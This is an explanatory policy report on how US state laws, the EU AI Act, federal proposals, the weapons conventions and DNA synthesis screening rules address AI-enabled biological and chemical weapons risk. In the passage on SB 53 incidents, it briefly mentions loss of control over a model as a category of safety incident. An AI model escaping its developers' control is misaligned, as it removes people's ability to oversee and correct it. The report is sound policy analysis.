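With no federal law in place, states have written their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists developers' main duties under the law: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

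According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualties and the weapons help as if either would be enough, but the Assembly's wording requires both. Help with a crude poison that could harm only ten people would therefore not count.

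The law also excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Uplift trials make the same comparison, but the law's baseline is stricter, so a company can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties relevant to CBRN risk |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days |
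| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

The New York law also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, which would address the complaint that developers assess their own work. The first audits are at least a year away.

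*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. This is mostly right. The law does make large developers follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to add safeguards at a certain threshold becomes enforceable. But each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026.

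A law that prescribed particular tests would risk becoming outdated. A legislature that had required the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, would soon have had to replace it because models became too capable for it. Requiring companies to explain their methods avoids this problem but lets them choose weak methods.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning serious harms on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Under the code, companies must always examine four types of risk, including CBRN risk. They should also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and restrict or withhold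 a model that exceeds that level.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way, as Meta must after refusing to sign in 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law therefore requires American developers that sell their models in Europe to assess biological risk.

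### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement, not a law. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits could start a year earlier than those in Illinois. But the accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, and the government can't fine a signatory simply for leaving.

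By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most capable models. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three has become law.

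The government can already stop a model in some circumstances, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But it has no legal process for deciding beforehand which models officials will examine, for which dangers, and what result would block a release. Without one, developers don't know what standard to prepare for, and the public can't tell whether officials would act as quickly over a biological danger as over hacking.

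### What the weapons conventions prohibit

Laws about AI developers are new, but biological and chemical weapons have been illegal for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It therefore covers a virus designed by an AI system just as it covers one taken from nature. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, likewise covers newly invented poisons.

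Both treaties bind states, which must prohibit the same acts by people on their territory. Someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who learned from a textbook. These laws can punish an attacker and may deter one who expects to survive, but they don't require the chatbot's developer to do anything in advance.

The two treaties differ most in how they check that members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate in The Hague that visits declared chemical plants, and in 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member, though none has. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union was a member when it built up Biopreparat. Negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected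 the draft, and members now rely on yearly declarations that many don't submit.

This weakness limits how much anyone can learn from Anthropic's five biology cases. Koblentz wanted more evidence about the institutes involved, but no international inspector has a routine right to visit them. AI may make verification even harder, because research on a computer leaves inspectors much less to see than the chemicals they can measure in a plant, and a vaccine project may use the same software as a weapons project.

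### Screening DNA orders

Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. A supplier that checks its orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer got the idea from Claude, an open-weight model or a library. These checks don't need AI developers' cooperation and still work if the developers' safeguards fail.

American policy on this has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The resulting framework of 2024 outlived the order itself, but in May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers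 federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are, screen orders for dangerous sequences, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* emphasises that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening systems, whereas suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the old framework.

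A violation of the policy can end a grant immediately and make the recipient ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main limitation is that it applies only to recipients of federal funding, which leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The loner whom Amodei fears is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy protects against such a person only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Many may do so, since running separate systems for federally funded and other customers would be awkward, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

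Biosecurity specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its work in the short time allowed. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would push suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

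Congress could extend screening to private customers. A bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require screening by every company that sells to US customers, along with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which Microsoft's team found to be a weakness in screening.

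Mandatory synthesis screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it in June. Supporting it is easy for them, because another industry would do the screening. Leaders of American DNA companies signed too, which is more telling, although careful suppliers would gain from a rule that made their cheaper competitors screen as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to the large US market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

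### Does any US law require a test for biological risk?

Inglesby complained that no US policy requires anyone to assess leading models or specialised biological models for biological risk. Gounder said that no US law had required Anthropic to build the filter that caught some of the requests in its five cases, or to publish what it found.

Inglesby's claim still holds at the federal level. Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, its successor is voluntary and deals with hacking, and the DNA policy covers DNA orders rather than AI models. Bettelheim and Owens describe the federal system as voluntary consultations between developers and officials. They report growing calls for mandatory review, perhaps by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

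California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also follow that procedure and publish a summary of the results. A company that never looked at biological risk would have trouble complying. But the law doesn't prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable result, so it doesn't guarantee that a company's assessment is any good.

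Gounder's narrower point also holds up. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents mostly involve actual harm, such as a catastrophe or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. Five scientists' use of Claude for suspicious but possibly legitimate research, with no known injuries, would probably not qualify, so Anthropic could have closed the accounts without telling anyone.

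For specialised biological models, Inglesby's claim needs almost no qualification. The DNA model Evo 2 shows why. A common estimate of the computing needed for training multiplies six by the number of weights and the amount of data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

$$6\times(4\times 10^{10})\times(9.3\times 10^{12})\approx 2.2\times 10^{24}$$

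That is 22 times the biological threshold in the revoked order, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. The California legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found, in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Federal research policy leaves the same gap. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, including experiments that build such a pathogen from a computer's design. But Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". Officials from several agencies will monitor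 the field instead.
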